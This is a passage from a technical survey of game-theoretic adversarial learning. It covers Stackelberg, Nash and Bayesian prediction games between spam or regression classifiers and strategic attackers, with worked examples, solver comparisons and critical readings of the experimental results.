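Brückner and Scheffer avoided the corners by letting the features take any value. They also assumed that the attacker's loss g is a smooth, convex function of the score, and that he is penalized for the squared distance he moves each message.

Any change to a message has a part in the direction of w and a part at right angles to it. The score w·x′ᵢ depends only on the first part, but the attacker pays for both. He therefore leaves out the second part, and the altered message is

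x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw

for some number τᵢ, which is negative when he lowers the score. The new score is w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖².

To find τᵢ, set the slope of the attacker's cost with respect to x′ᵢ to zero. Writing g′ for the slope of his loss with respect to the score, this gives

aᵢ g′(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) w + (μ/n)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0,

and therefore

τᵢ = −(n aᵢ/μ) g′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ).

The unknown τᵢ appears on both sides, but there is only one solution. As τᵢ increases, the left side rises, while the right side stays level or falls because g is convex. The learner's problem is now

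minimise over w and τ: Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

subject to the equation for τᵢ for every message i.

The main theorem is that a solution of this single problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium. For 400 emails from the provider's collection, the attacker's reply shrinks from over 200 million numbers to 400. The inner maximum also disappears. Several emails may have the same best feature values, but the filter gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the learner which one the attacker sends.

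The hardest assumption to meet is that every possible list of numbers is the feature vector of some input. This is false for features that record whether a word is present. Suppose w = (3, 4), τ = −0.02, and an email contains the first word but not the second. The attacker changes its feature vector from (1, 0) to (0.94, −0.08), but these features can only be 0 or 1 in a real email. Brückner therefore calls the result a relaxed problem. Its solution predicts how far scores will fall but not what spammers will write.

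The new problem is also not convex in general. Brückner and Scheffer used sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler quadratic one near the current point. The method can stop at a local optimum, whereas the theorem applies to the global optimum.

The method also works with kernels, because the problem depends on the emails only through the scores and ‖w‖², and the learner can calculate both from a kernel function. With a kernel, the learner can't reconstruct the altered emails, but it doesn't need them to use the filter.

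### Three kinds of attacker

Brückner and Scheffer worked out three versions of the game, which differ in the attacker's loss.

In the worst-case version, the attacker's loss is minus the learner's loss. The attacker's objective still includes a transformation cost, so the game is not quite zero-sum. The two losses cannot both be convex unless they are linear, so the theorem doesn't apply. Brückner and Scheffer replaced the transformation cost with a limit on how far each message can move. With the hinge loss, the learner's problem is then a case of the invariant support vector machine of Teo and colleagues.

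However, a penalty on distance is not fully interchangeable with a fixed limit. With w = (3, 4), equal weights for all messages and μ = 50, an attacker who faces the penalty moves a message by 0.1, which lowers its margin by 0.5. If the margin starts above 1.25, he leaves the message alone because the penalty would exceed his gain from the damage. An attacker with a fixed limit of 0.1 faces no penalty within that limit, so he has no reason to hold back.

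In the linear version, the attacker's loss is the score itself, so he wants every message to score as low as possible. The slope g′ is always 1, and if all messages are weighted equally, τᵢ = −1/μ for each. With w = (3, 4) and μ = 50, ‖w‖² is 25 and every score falls by 25/50 = 0.5. To have no hinge loss after the change, spam needs an original score of at least 1.5 instead of the usual 1, and legitimate mail needs −0.5 or lower instead of −1. The result is a support vector machine with uneven margins, a method that already existed for other purposes, except that here the shift depends on w. Doubling w to (6, 8) would make every score fall by 2. As μ grows, the shift shrinks toward zero and the method approaches an ordinary support vector machine.

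If the filter also adds a constant to the score, and training can set that constant freely, the linear version with equal weights differs very little from an ordinary support vector machine. Lowering every score by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the constant, so training produces the same weights and a constant that is higher by ‖w‖²/μ. The filter blocks more mail but ranks messages in the same order.

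The linear version can also be convex. The only term that can prevent this is −‖w‖²/μ in the loss of a legitimate message, max(0, 1 + w·xᵢ − ‖w‖²/μ). Adding ‖w‖²/μ to this loss gives the larger of ‖w‖²/μ and 1 + w·xᵢ, which is convex. The regulariser is large enough to provide this added term for every legitimate message if λμ is at least twice their total weight. If legitimate messages make up half the weight, λμ must be at least 1, which is also the condition for a unique Nash equilibrium with equal weights.

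The logistic version uses the attacker's loss from Nash logistic regression, so the attacker responds to a given filter in the same way. When all messages have equal weight, a message's score falls by p‖w‖²/μ, where p is the spam probability that the filter assigns to the altered message. With w = (3, 4) and μ = 50, the score falls by 0.44 if it ends at 2, but by only 0.02 if it ends at −3. There is no formula for τᵢ, so Brückner and Scheffer used Ipopt, a general nonlinear solver.

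For each version, the table shows the original score that gives a message a margin of exactly 1 after the attack when w = (3, 4).

| Attacker | Spam | Legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| Worst-case, distance limit 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear, μ = 50 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Logistic, μ = 50 | 1.37 | −0.87 |

The worst-case attacker pushes legitimate mail towards the spam folder. The other two attackers represent honest senders as well as spammers, so they lower the spam score of legitimate mail.

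### What the learner gains by committing

A Nash learner chooses the best w for a fixed set of altered messages, while a Stackelberg learner also accounts for how the messages would change if it chose a different w.

Suppose there is a single spam message with one feature, equal to 1, and let λ = 1 and μ = 2. The learner uses the hinge loss. The attacker uses the linear loss, so he responds to any weight w by changing the feature to 1 − w/2.

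| Learner | Weight | Altered feature | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attacker | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Stackelberg | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Stackelberg learner chooses a smaller weight because the attacker then changes the message less. Most of the reduction in the learner's objective comes from expecting an attack at all, and committing first reduces it by only another 0.03. If the attacker never sees the filter and makes the Nash change, the Stackelberg learner's objective is 0.79, slightly above the Nash learner's 0.78.

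### Results on email

Brückner and Scheffer tested the three versions on the same four email collections as the Nash filters. They followed much the same procedure, except that they drew the training samples from the 4,000 oldest emails. The learner used the logistic loss in all three versions, so the worst-case version was not exactly the invariant support vector machine. They also tested the invariant support vector machine itself, with an attacker who scales features up or down.

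The table gives each version's significant wins and losses over the 80 test periods.

| Compared with | Worst-case version | Linear version | Logistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 50–8 | 54–6 | 69–6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 29–0 | 48–6 | 57–5 |
| Invariant support vector machine | 10–39 | 23–20 | 30–18 |
| Nash logistic regression | 2–57 | 17–33 | 16–14 |
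| Worst-case version | – | 46–17 | 48–9 |
| Linear version | – | – | 23–10 |

The logistic version won more often than it lost against every other method, but against Nash logistic regression it won only 16 periods and lost 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The two methods have the same loss functions and differ in the order of moves, so this comparison is the most direct test of moving first, and it shows no clear benefit. Nash logistic regression had a slightly better record than the Stackelberg version against the ordinary support vector machine, winning 72 periods and losing none.

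The learner moves first in both the worst-case and the logistic versions, yet the logistic version won 48–9. The results therefore support giving the attacker his own goals more than they support either order of moves.

These results are weak evidence about commitment in any case because no attacker adapted to the filters, as was also true in the Nash experiments on later mail. A proper test of the Stackelberg filter would let an attacker probe it and then write new spam.

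The invariant support vector machine beat the ordinary support vector machine 64–2 in this 2011 study but lost to it 20–30 in the 2012 study by Brückner and colleagues. The attacker could scale features in the 2011 study but only delete them in the 2012 one. The wider set of changes may explain the better result in 2011, as scaling had also done slightly better than deletion in the tests by Teo and colleagues.

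But the researchers also changed how they tuned the filters, from cross-validation within the 400 training emails in 2011 to a separate set of later emails in 2012. Even the ranking of the two ordinary methods reversed. Logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44–6 in the first study and lost to it 2–40 in the second. The choice between scaling and deletion therefore can't explain all the differences between the two studies' results, and small differences between any of these filters may depend on the tuning.

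The linear and logistic versions outperformed ordinary training by the widest margin when training sets were small, as the Nash filters did. Both took much longer to train than the ordinary methods, though the linear version was the fastest of the game-based methods.

Brückner and Scheffer also measured how the attacker in the logistic version changed the training emails. With μ = 4, he added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removed 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and removed 1.6. With μ = 1024, he added and removed less than one word per spam message. The predicted changes thus depend heavily on μ, which Brückner and colleagues found hard to estimate from past mail.

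### The case for letting the attacker lead

Liu and Chawla reverse the order of moves in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (2009), making the attacker the leader and the classifier the follower. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton do the same in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010). They argue that companies usually adjust a filter after noticing a change in the spam. The company chooses the features and the type of classifier before the game starts, and replacing these takes much more work than retraining the classifier with new weights.

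In this game, the attacker picks a transformation T of the "bad" items, and the learner then fits the best classifier to the transformed data. The attacker anticipates this and chooses the T that will earn him the most after the learner retrains. For example, malware that sends spam from a hijacked computer can avoid detection by sending fewer emails, but it earns nothing if it sends almost none. The company trying to detect it can lower its alarm threshold, but a very low threshold flags too many innocent computers. The game settles at a volume of spam that neither side wants to change.

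Calculating the attacker's profit from even one transformation requires training a new classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimated the profit by random sampling and searched for the best T with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

One of their simulations had a single feature, with an average of 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones. Without an attack, the best classifier had an error of 0.22%. The attacker could multiply the feature of every bad item by a constant. He earned 1 for each undetected item, minus a penalty of *a* for each unit of change in the feature. When *a* was 0.2 or more, his profit at the equilibrium was close to zero, and the classifier's error fell sharply as *a* increased further. At *a* = 0.2, moving a typical bad item from 1 to 5 incurs a penalty of 0.8, which leaves a profit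 of 0.2.

Brückner and Scheffer objected that an attacker who moves first reveals how future data will differ before the learner chooses a classifier. The learner then only has to fit a classifier to the changed data, which is hardly an adversarial problem. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues agree that the learner's part is ordinary training once T is known, but for them the hard part is predicting which T the attacker will choose. They use that prediction to decide which features are worth paying for, since a feature that works well at first may be useless once attackers adapt.

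A provider that needs a filter today, before spammers react, therefore needs the model in which the learner leads, while one deciding whether to maintain an expensive blacklist for years may learn more from the other model.

Researchers on both sides later worked with the opposite order. Brückner's thesis includes a learner that has the unlabelled test emails before training. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) gives reasons for the learner to lead. Antivirus companies release their software before attackers respond to it, and a leader can base its classifier on features that are hard for attackers to change. In recent work on solvers, such as *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), the learner still moves first.

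### The slower player leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that which player leads depends on how often each one updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best reply to it, so the learner leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, each new campaign soon faces a filter trained on it. A sensible spammer then plans for the retrained filter and so becomes the leader. A provider with enough data and computing power can choose its role by deciding how often to retrain.

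Whether the learner does better by leading or following depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse, because the follower can adapt to what the leader has done. In other games, either role can be better. In the three-by-three game with filters R1, R2 and R3, the learner's cost is 2 if it leads. If the attacker leads, he chooses to rewrite the spam, and the learner replies with R1 at a cost of 3.

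Zrnic and colleagues also found cases in which both players prefer the attacker to lead. In one of them, the learner predicts a number by linear regression, and people who want a high prediction can all shift their features by the same amount, up to a distance B. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, there is no noise, and B = 2. If the learner leads, its loss is 0.4 and the average gain in people's predictions is also 0.4. If the people lead, the learner's loss falls to 0.25 and their gain rises to 0.5. They shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner rely less on those features.

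This example depends on the regression having no constant term. With a constant term, the learner could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone, and its loss would be zero whichever player moved first. But Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression in which only one class can change its features, so a constant term cannot cancel the shift. In that setting, neither player does worse when the attackers lead, and in some cases both do better.

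They also simulated logistic regression with attackers who have a linear gain and a squared-distance cost, as in the linear version of the Stackelberg prediction game. When this cost was low, both players again did better if the attackers led. When it was 20 times as high, the advantage was smaller, and it vanished when 90% of the data belonged to the class whose inputs could not change.

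## Ways to solve the classifier's side of a Stackelberg game

The solver that Brückner and Scheffer used for their Stackelberg game can stop at a local optimum, and their theorem covers only attackers with a convex loss and unrestricted features. Some later researchers chose a loss simple enough to guarantee that the learner finds the best weights, while others allowed more complicated attackers and accepted weaker guarantees.

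### Squared loss for both players

The first method with a global guarantee came in 2020 from Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*. In their game the learner predicts a number, such as a wine's quality score, and the attacker wants it to predict a different number. For input i, let yᵢ be the true value and zᵢ the attacker's target. The attacker changes xᵢ to the x′ᵢ that minimises

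(w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + c‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where c is his cost constant, which does the job of μ in the earlier games. The learner trains on examples that it has verified as unaltered, and it has to know or guess the attacker's target for each one.

As in the 2011 game, the attacker moves an input only in the direction of w, so x′ = x + τw for some number τ. Let s = w·x be the original score and N = ‖w‖² the squared norm of the weights. The new score is s + τN, and the attacker's cost is

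(s + τN − z)² + cτ²N.

Setting the slope with respect to τ to zero gives τ = (z − s)/(c + N). The attacked prediction is therefore

s + τN = (c·s + N·z)/(c + N).

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target. With an original prediction of 10, a target of 4, a squared norm of 1 and c = 3, the average is (30 + 4)/4 = 8.5. The attacker stops there because the penalty for changing the input further would exceed the gain from getting closer to 4.

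Larger weights pull the average towards the attacker's target, because the same change in the features then moves the prediction further. If the squared norm were 9 and the score still 10, the attacked prediction would be 5.5. The game therefore discourages large weights even without a regulariser. The learner's problem is now

minimise over w: Σᵢ [(c w·xᵢ + ‖w‖²zᵢ)/(c + ‖w‖²) − yᵢ]².

The attacker's optimisation problem is gone, but the objective is still not convex. Suppose one input has a single feature equal to 1, a true value of 1 and a target of 0, and let c = 1. The attacked prediction is w/(1 + w²). The best weight is 1, which gives a prediction of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. A solver that starts at w = −2 and only follows the slope down will make the weight more and more negative. Its loss falls from 1.96 towards 1, and it never reaches the solution at w = 1.

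Squared loss suits regression better than classification. If spam has the label +1, a spam message with a score of 3 has a loss of 4, although the filter classifies it correctly. Likewise, a sender with a target of −1 would alter a message that scores −3 to raise its score toward −1, although the filter already accepts it. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, which summarizes the referees' opinions, listed the "fairly narrow" setting among the main concerns.

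### From about thirty programs to one

Bishop and colleagues solve the problem by searching for the lowest achievable loss. The learner's objective is a fraction with the numerator Σᵢ (c w·xᵢ + ‖w‖²zᵢ − (c + ‖w‖²)yᵢ)² and the denominator (c + ‖w‖²)². For a guess q at the lowest loss, they calculate

F(q) = minimum over w of [numerator − q · denominator].

If F(q) is negative, some w has a loss below q, so q is too high. If F(q) is positive, q is too low. The search starts with the interval from 0 to Σᵢ yᵢ², the loss when w = 0, and halves the interval in each round. Reaching a precision of ε takes at most log₂(2Σᵢ yᵢ²/ε) rounds. If Σᵢ yᵢ² is 1,000 and ε is one millionth, that is 31 rounds.

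Calculating F(q) is itself a non-convex problem. However, if a new variable *a* stands for ‖w‖², the expression in brackets is quadratic in w and *a*, and the only constraint is a = ‖w‖², so the S-lemma applies. Suppose a quadratic function h takes both positive and negative values. By this theorem, another quadratic function f is non-negative wherever h is zero if and only if f + λh is non-negative everywhere for some number λ. This turns each round into a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The search therefore converges to the global optimum.

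Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, made q one of the unknowns. Their program finds the largest q for which some λ satisfies the condition in the S-lemma, and this q is the lowest achievable loss. A single semidefinite program replaces the roughly 30 that the search needed in their tests. It also avoids a gap in the earlier guarantee, which assumes an exact solution in every round, whereas real solvers return approximations whose errors can accumulate.

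A change of coordinates then reduces the semidefinite program to a second-order cone program. With n features, each step of the solver takes time proportional to n instead of n³. The change of coordinates requires computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with n + 1 rows.

On artificial data with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 features, the original search took over two hours, the single semidefinite program about three minutes, and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The researchers report a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but this excludes the eigenvalue calculation, which took another 0.41 seconds. With that time included, the cone program was about 9,700 times as fast as the search.

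### Least squares on a sphere

The eigenvalue calculation becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with another change of variables. Let α = ‖w‖²/c and define

u = 2w/(√c(1 + α)) and h = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

Then ‖u‖² + h² = 1, so u and h together are a point on a sphere of radius 1. The attacked prediction for input i becomes

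(√c/2) u·xᵢ + (1 + h)zᵢ/2.

In the example with a score of 10 and a target of 4, α is 1/3 and h is −1/2. The two terms are 7.5 and 1, which again add to 8.5. Since this expression is linear in u and h, the learner has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. This problem is equivalent to the original one as long as some finite w is optimal.

The sphere also helps the solver that went the wrong way, because infinitely large weights of either sign correspond to the same point, h = 1 at the top. In the one-feature example, the sphere is a circle and w = −2 is the point (−0.8, 0.6). A search that reduces the loss from there moves over the top of the circle and down the other side to (1, 0), the best weight, w = 1.

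Wang, Huang and colleagues tried two solvers. The first, a Krylov subspace method, adds one search direction per round. It uses the data only in matrix-vector products, so zeros add no computing time. This suits text, because an email contains very few of the words in the vocabulary. The time to get within ε of the lowest loss grows roughly as N/√ε, where N is the number of non-zero entries in the data. The method reaches the global optimum under a condition that held for all their datasets, and a randomised variant does so without the condition. The second solver, a Riemannian trust-region method, moves along the surface of the sphere. It guarantees only a stationary point, where the loss has no slope in any direction along the surface.

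The table gives times in seconds on artificial data. The first column comes from the 2021 tests and the other two from the 2022 tests. The times for the cone program include the eigenvalue calculation.

| Solver | 1,000 inputs, 2,000 features | 5,000 inputs, 10,000 features | 15,000 inputs, 30,000 features, 0.01% non-zero | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated semidefinite programs | 7,496 | – | – | Global, if every program is solved exactly |
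| Single semidefinite program | 178 | – | – | Global |
| Second-order cone program | 0.8 | 95 | 991 | Global |
| Sphere, Riemannian method | – | 53 | 2.2 | Stationary point |
| Sphere, Krylov method | – | 1.6 | 0.04 | Global |

In the 2022 tests on four real datasets, the sphere solvers' losses differed from the cone program's by less than 0.01%. The newer solvers are faster but do not produce better predictions.

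*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* gives another solver for the sphere problem. The solver keeps two copies of the unknown point, one updated to reduce the squared error and the other kept on the sphere, and uses a penalty to bring them together. Each round solves a system of linear equations with the same matrix, so the solver factorises the matrix once and reuses the result.

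The paper's claim of global optimality is weaker than its title suggests. It proves that any limit of the algorithm is a stationary point, then argues that every such point is globally optimal because strong duality holds. But a stationary point on a sphere can also be a maximum. In the one-feature example, w = −1 is a stationary point and has the highest possible loss, 2.25. The optimality conditions in the 2022 paper rule out such points with an extra requirement, which stationary points don't always meet.

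The evidence that global solutions predict better comes from small regression tests. Bishop and colleagues used data on medical costs and red wine, and in some experiments their method had half the mean squared error of existing methods. In the 2021 tests on 1,599 red wines, the three global methods had the lowest average error, ahead of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) and the 2011 approach. The researchers used real wine data but invented the dishonest producers, and in one version every producer of a wine rated below 6 wanted a 6. In practice, a learner would have to guess the ratings producers wanted.

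### Differentiating through the attacker's reply

When the attacker's reply has no formula, the learner can simulate it. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) let the attacker take T gradient steps against the learner's current weights w. They then compute the gradient of the learner's loss with respect to w, including the effect of w on the attack, and use it to update w.

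In the earlier example with one spam message, the learner's loss is max(0, 1 − wx′) + w²/2, and the attacker replies with x′ = 1 − w/2. At the Nash weight of 0.67, the slope of the loss is zero if x′ stays fixed. But raising w also lowers x′, and including this effect makes the slope 0.33. The learner therefore reduces w to the Stackelberg weight of 0.5, where the full slope is zero.

There are two ways to calculate the indirect effect. The backward method stores all T versions of the attack and then works through them from last to first. It takes about T times as long as evaluating the players' objectives once, and its memory use also grows with T. The forward method updates the derivatives of the attack at every step and discards the earlier versions, but its running time also grows with the number of variables the attacker controls.

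Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each. In their scenario, a rival producer hacks the wine-rating system to try to make every rating 0. The attacker controlled about 36,000 numbers, which made the forward method impractical. Training took 131.6 seconds on average with T = 100. As the attacker put more weight on fooling the system, the error of ridge regression rose, while the error of the Stackelberg model stayed almost constant. The attacker in the test had exactly the costs that the learner assumed.

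Both players had squared losses in this test, so a formula could have given the attacker's reply without the simulation. The method is more useful for other smooth losses, and standard automatic differentiation software can run it. But memory could be a problem for text. Storing 100 versions of the attack for 400 emails from the provider's collection would mean storing over 20 billion numbers.

The method assumes that the attacker has one best reply to each w and that his gradient steps lead to it. Under these assumptions, the simulated attack approaches the true reply as T grows. The learner's descent can still end at a local optimum. On the wine data, all 20 runs from random starting weights converged, but that doesn't prove they reached the global optimum.

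### An attacker who writes new messages

Benfield and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the attacker's problem is convex and that he has a single best reply. Their attacker chooses how often each word should appear and randomly generates new spam to match, instead of altering existing messages. The learner fits its filter to the original training data plus this new spam.

For each word in each message, the model draws a random number v between 0 and 1 before the game starts. The message contains the word if v is above a threshold β. With β = 0.8, about 20% of the messages contain the word. Because a sudden jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, Benfield and colleagues replace it with the smooth curve

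t = [tanh(α(v − β)) + 1]/2,

where α sets the steepness. With α = 100 and β = 0.8, t is 0.12 for v = 0.79, 0.88 for v = 0.81, and almost exactly 1 for v = 0.85. The attacker chooses α and β for every word. With 1,000 words he has 2,000 variables, regardless of the number of messages.

Let θ stand for all these variables, F(w, θ) for the learner's loss and f(w, θ) for the attacker's. The attacker uses the logistic loss with the labels swapped, so his loss is low when the filter classifies his spam as legitimate mail. The learner seeks the pessimistic solution, so it chooses w to minimise the largest value of F(w, θ) among all θ that minimise f(w, θ).

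Ties between the attacker's best replies can matter with these losses. If two spam messages both score 0, the attacker and the learner each have a total loss of 1.39. If the scores are 1 and −2.58 instead, the attacker's total is still 1.39, but the learner's is 2.97. If both attacks were best replies, a pessimistic learner would prepare for the second.

Benfield and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is not convex and that the attacker can have several best replies. Their proof of the second point uses two settings of α and β that generate the same message, so the attacker's choice between them makes no difference to the learner.

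### Solving the pessimistic problem

Replacing the attacker's minimisation with the condition that his loss has zero slope is unreliable here, because a non-convex loss also has zero slope at maxima and local minima. Benfield and colleagues start instead from the value function φ(w), the lowest loss that the attacker can achieve against w. His best replies are the θ for which f(w, θ) ≤ φ(w), and this is true whether or not f is convex. From this description they derive conditions for a local optimum and arrive at the system

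∇_w F = 0, ∇_θ F − λ∇_θ f = 0, ∇_θ f = 0, with λ ≥ 0,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the variables in the subscript. They added the last equation because the first two do not guarantee that θ is a best reply. But the last equation is the zero-slope condition again, so the system can still accept an attack that is not the attacker's best.

Another weakness of the first equation is that it treats the attack as fixed. Benfield and colleagues note that their conditions match those for a saddle point or Nash equilibrium. In the example with one spam message, the first and last equations together give the Nash weight of 0.67, not the Stackelberg weight of 0.5. Benfield and colleagues' theorem excludes this example by assuming that the attacker's loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from his nearest best reply. A smooth loss rises more slowly than this near a rounded minimum.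 A classifier trained by solving these equations may therefore lose much of the benefit of moving first.

With 1,000 words, the system has 5,000 equations and only 3,001 unknowns. The Levenberg-Marquardt method is suited to systems with more equations than unknowns. Let Φ be the list of errors in the equations and J the matrix of their derivatives. In each round, the method solves

(JᵀJ + ηI)d = −JᵀΦ

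for the step d, where I is the identity matrix. A large η gives small, cautious steps that reduce the total squared error. As η approaches zero, the steps become those of the Gauss-Newton method, which treats the equations as linear and is fast near a solution. Benfield and colleagues divide η by ten when progress slows. The method finds at best a stationary point.

### Later spam and fake reviews

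Benfield and colleagues evaluated the model on 68,338 emails from the TREC collections and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each collection and tested on later years. They scored the filters with P4, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for both classes. Unlike the F-measure, P4 is 0 for a filter that blocks everything.

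On email, the new model did no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, and generally did worse. From 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model every year for at least one setting of ρ, the amount of spam the attacker could generate. On reviews, the 2011 model won under every setting from 2004 to 2006. The new model matched or beat it for at least one setting from 2007 on, and won under every setting from 2012 to 2014.

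"At least one setting" is a generous standard, because a provider has to choose one of the seven settings before seeing future mail. Small amounts of generated spam, 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training data, worked best. On email, 25% gave the worst results in every year but one. Benfield and colleagues think larger amounts let the attacker distort the training data so much that it no longer resembles reality.

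The results also depended heavily on the starting value of β. They were most consistent when β started from word frequencies that imitated a sample of real messages. This sensitivity may be partly because the curve is almost flat except close to the threshold when α is large, so the slope of the attacker's loss can be near zero even far from his best reply. Strictly, he has no best reply in these tests, because he faces no penalty for changing words and the curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so he can always lower his loss a little further.

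### Limiting what the attacker may change

An attacker who faces no penalty for changing messages can also produce ones that no spammer would send. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the spam message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn texts into lists of numbers, and trained a filter on these. Rewriting the message as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" got it past the filter and gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gave a loss of only 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would send the letters.

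In the 2025 model, the attacker alters real messages, and each altered version must stay similar to its original. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two messages' lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The rewritten message has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and the random letters have 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 excludes only the random letters. The 2011 method cannot use this limit because the set of allowed messages is not convex.

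Cosine similarity restricts only the direction of the list. Multiplying every number in the list by ten leaves the similarity at 1 but makes the score w·x ten times as large. The attacker can therefore still produce lists that no real email would have.

The limit adds conditions to the system of equations. Each limit has a multiplier, and at a solution either the multiplier is zero or the similarity is exactly at its minimum. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues turn these conditions into equations using the expression √(a² + b²) − a − b, which is zero exactly when neither a nor b is negative and at least one of them is zero. They again solve the equations with a Levenberg-Marquardt method, which still guarantees only a stationary point. The first equation still treats the attack as fixed.

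The researchers repeated the tests on emails and reviews with BERT features. The best restricted classifier for each year beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. The 2011 model generally did worse than the two newer ones on email, except in 2006, and struggled to beat logistic regression on reviews. The comparison again favours the new model, because they picked its best settings separately for each year. The new model's advantage over their own 2024 model was smaller.

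The restricted model's clearer improvement was in consistency. Over 100 random starting points, its scores varied much less than the 2024 model's, so a learner needs fewer attempts to find a good classifier. But the attacker in that comparison could alter only two messages and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.999. The median scores over all the test years differed from those of logistic regression by a total distance of about 0.014, so part of the consistency comes from how little the attacker could change. Lowering the minimum similarity to 0.9 gave the attacker more freedom and produced the worst median score of the three minimums tested.

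## When the attacker's aims and costs are uncertain

The Nash and Stackelberg prediction games require the learner to know the attacker's costs, including the constant μ, which Brückner and colleagues found hard to estimate from past mail. A learner unsure of these costs can instead describe a range of possible attackers and choose the classifier with either the lowest average loss or the lowest worst-case loss over that range.

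### A distribution over attackers

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) took the averaging approach in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*. In a Bayesian game, at least one player knows another's costs only as a probability distribution, called the prior. In their game, the attacker knows his own costs and the learner knows only the prior.

The learner predicts a number yᵢ for each input, and the attacker wants it to predict zᵢ instead. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, give the attacker's cost in the squared-loss version as

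Σᵢ aᵢ(w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The weight aᵢ measures how much he cares about fooling the learner on input i, compared with the trouble of changing it. The learner does not know these weights. For an input with original score s, target z and weight a, the attacker's best response moves the score to

(s + aNz)/(1 + aN), where N = ‖w‖².

This is the weighted average from the game of Bishop and colleagues, with a in place of 1/c.

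Suppose a spam message has the label 1 and a score of 1, the attacker's target is −1, and N = 1. If the weight a is 0, the attacker does nothing and the learner's squared error is 0. If a = 4, the score falls to −0.6 and the error is 2.56. A learner who considers these cases equally likely expects an average error of 1.28. A Nash learner who uses the average weight, a = 2, expects a score of −0.33 and an error of 1.78. It prepares for a stronger attack than it will face on average, because each increase in a moves the score by less than the one before.

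In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner has one weight vector and the attacker has a plan that lists his altered inputs for every possible value of his weights. Two conditions must hold:

- The learner's w minimises its cost averaged over the prior, with the attacker's plan held fixed.
- For each value of the attacker's weights, the plan gives a best response to w.

If the prior puts all its probability on one attacker, this is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the learner's average squared error is the squared error at the average attacked score plus the variance of the attacked score. In the example, both terms are 0.64. For a fixed plan, the variance is a quadratic penalty on w, so uncertainty about the attacker acts like additional regularisation.

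### Uniqueness, algorithms and a test on email

Großhans and colleagues found conditions for a unique equilibrium, but according to Guo and colleagues these cover only quadratic costs. Guo and colleagues extended the result to other smooth, convex costs, such as the logistic loss. Their condition is Rosen's inequality from the Nash game, averaged over the prior. If it holds and the action sets are convex, closed and bounded, the game has exactly one equilibrium. The learner still has to check the inequality for its own losses and prior.

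Großhans and colleagues compute the equilibrium with a fixed-point method that repeatedly computes the attacker's replies to the current w, approximating their average over the prior, and then finds the best w against those replies. Guo and colleagues point out that this method is not guaranteed to converge. For a prior with K possible attackers, they propose a method that converges under a stronger version of the uniqueness condition. Each iteration draws one attacker at random and takes a gradient step for only that attacker and the learner, so the time per iteration does not grow with K. Memory use still grows with K because the method stores a full set of altered inputs for every attacker.

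For squared attacker losses, Guo and colleagues substitute the formula for the attacker's reply into the learner's loss and minimise the average over random draws from the prior. This solves a Stackelberg learner's problem, but in the equilibrium they define, the learner treats the attacker's plan as fixed. The two solutions differ even when the learner knows the attacker's weight. With a single input x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, a = 1 and a regulariser of w²/2, the equilibrium is at w = 0.71, while their objective is smallest at w = 0.52.

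In tests on SpamBase with 500 training emails, 500 test emails and ten random splits, this method had a lower prediction error than the fixed-point method, ridge regression and a Nash learner that used the average of the prior. The Nash learner and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior had a small variance and badly when the variance was large. Some of the advantage over the fixed-point method may arise because the two methods solve different games.

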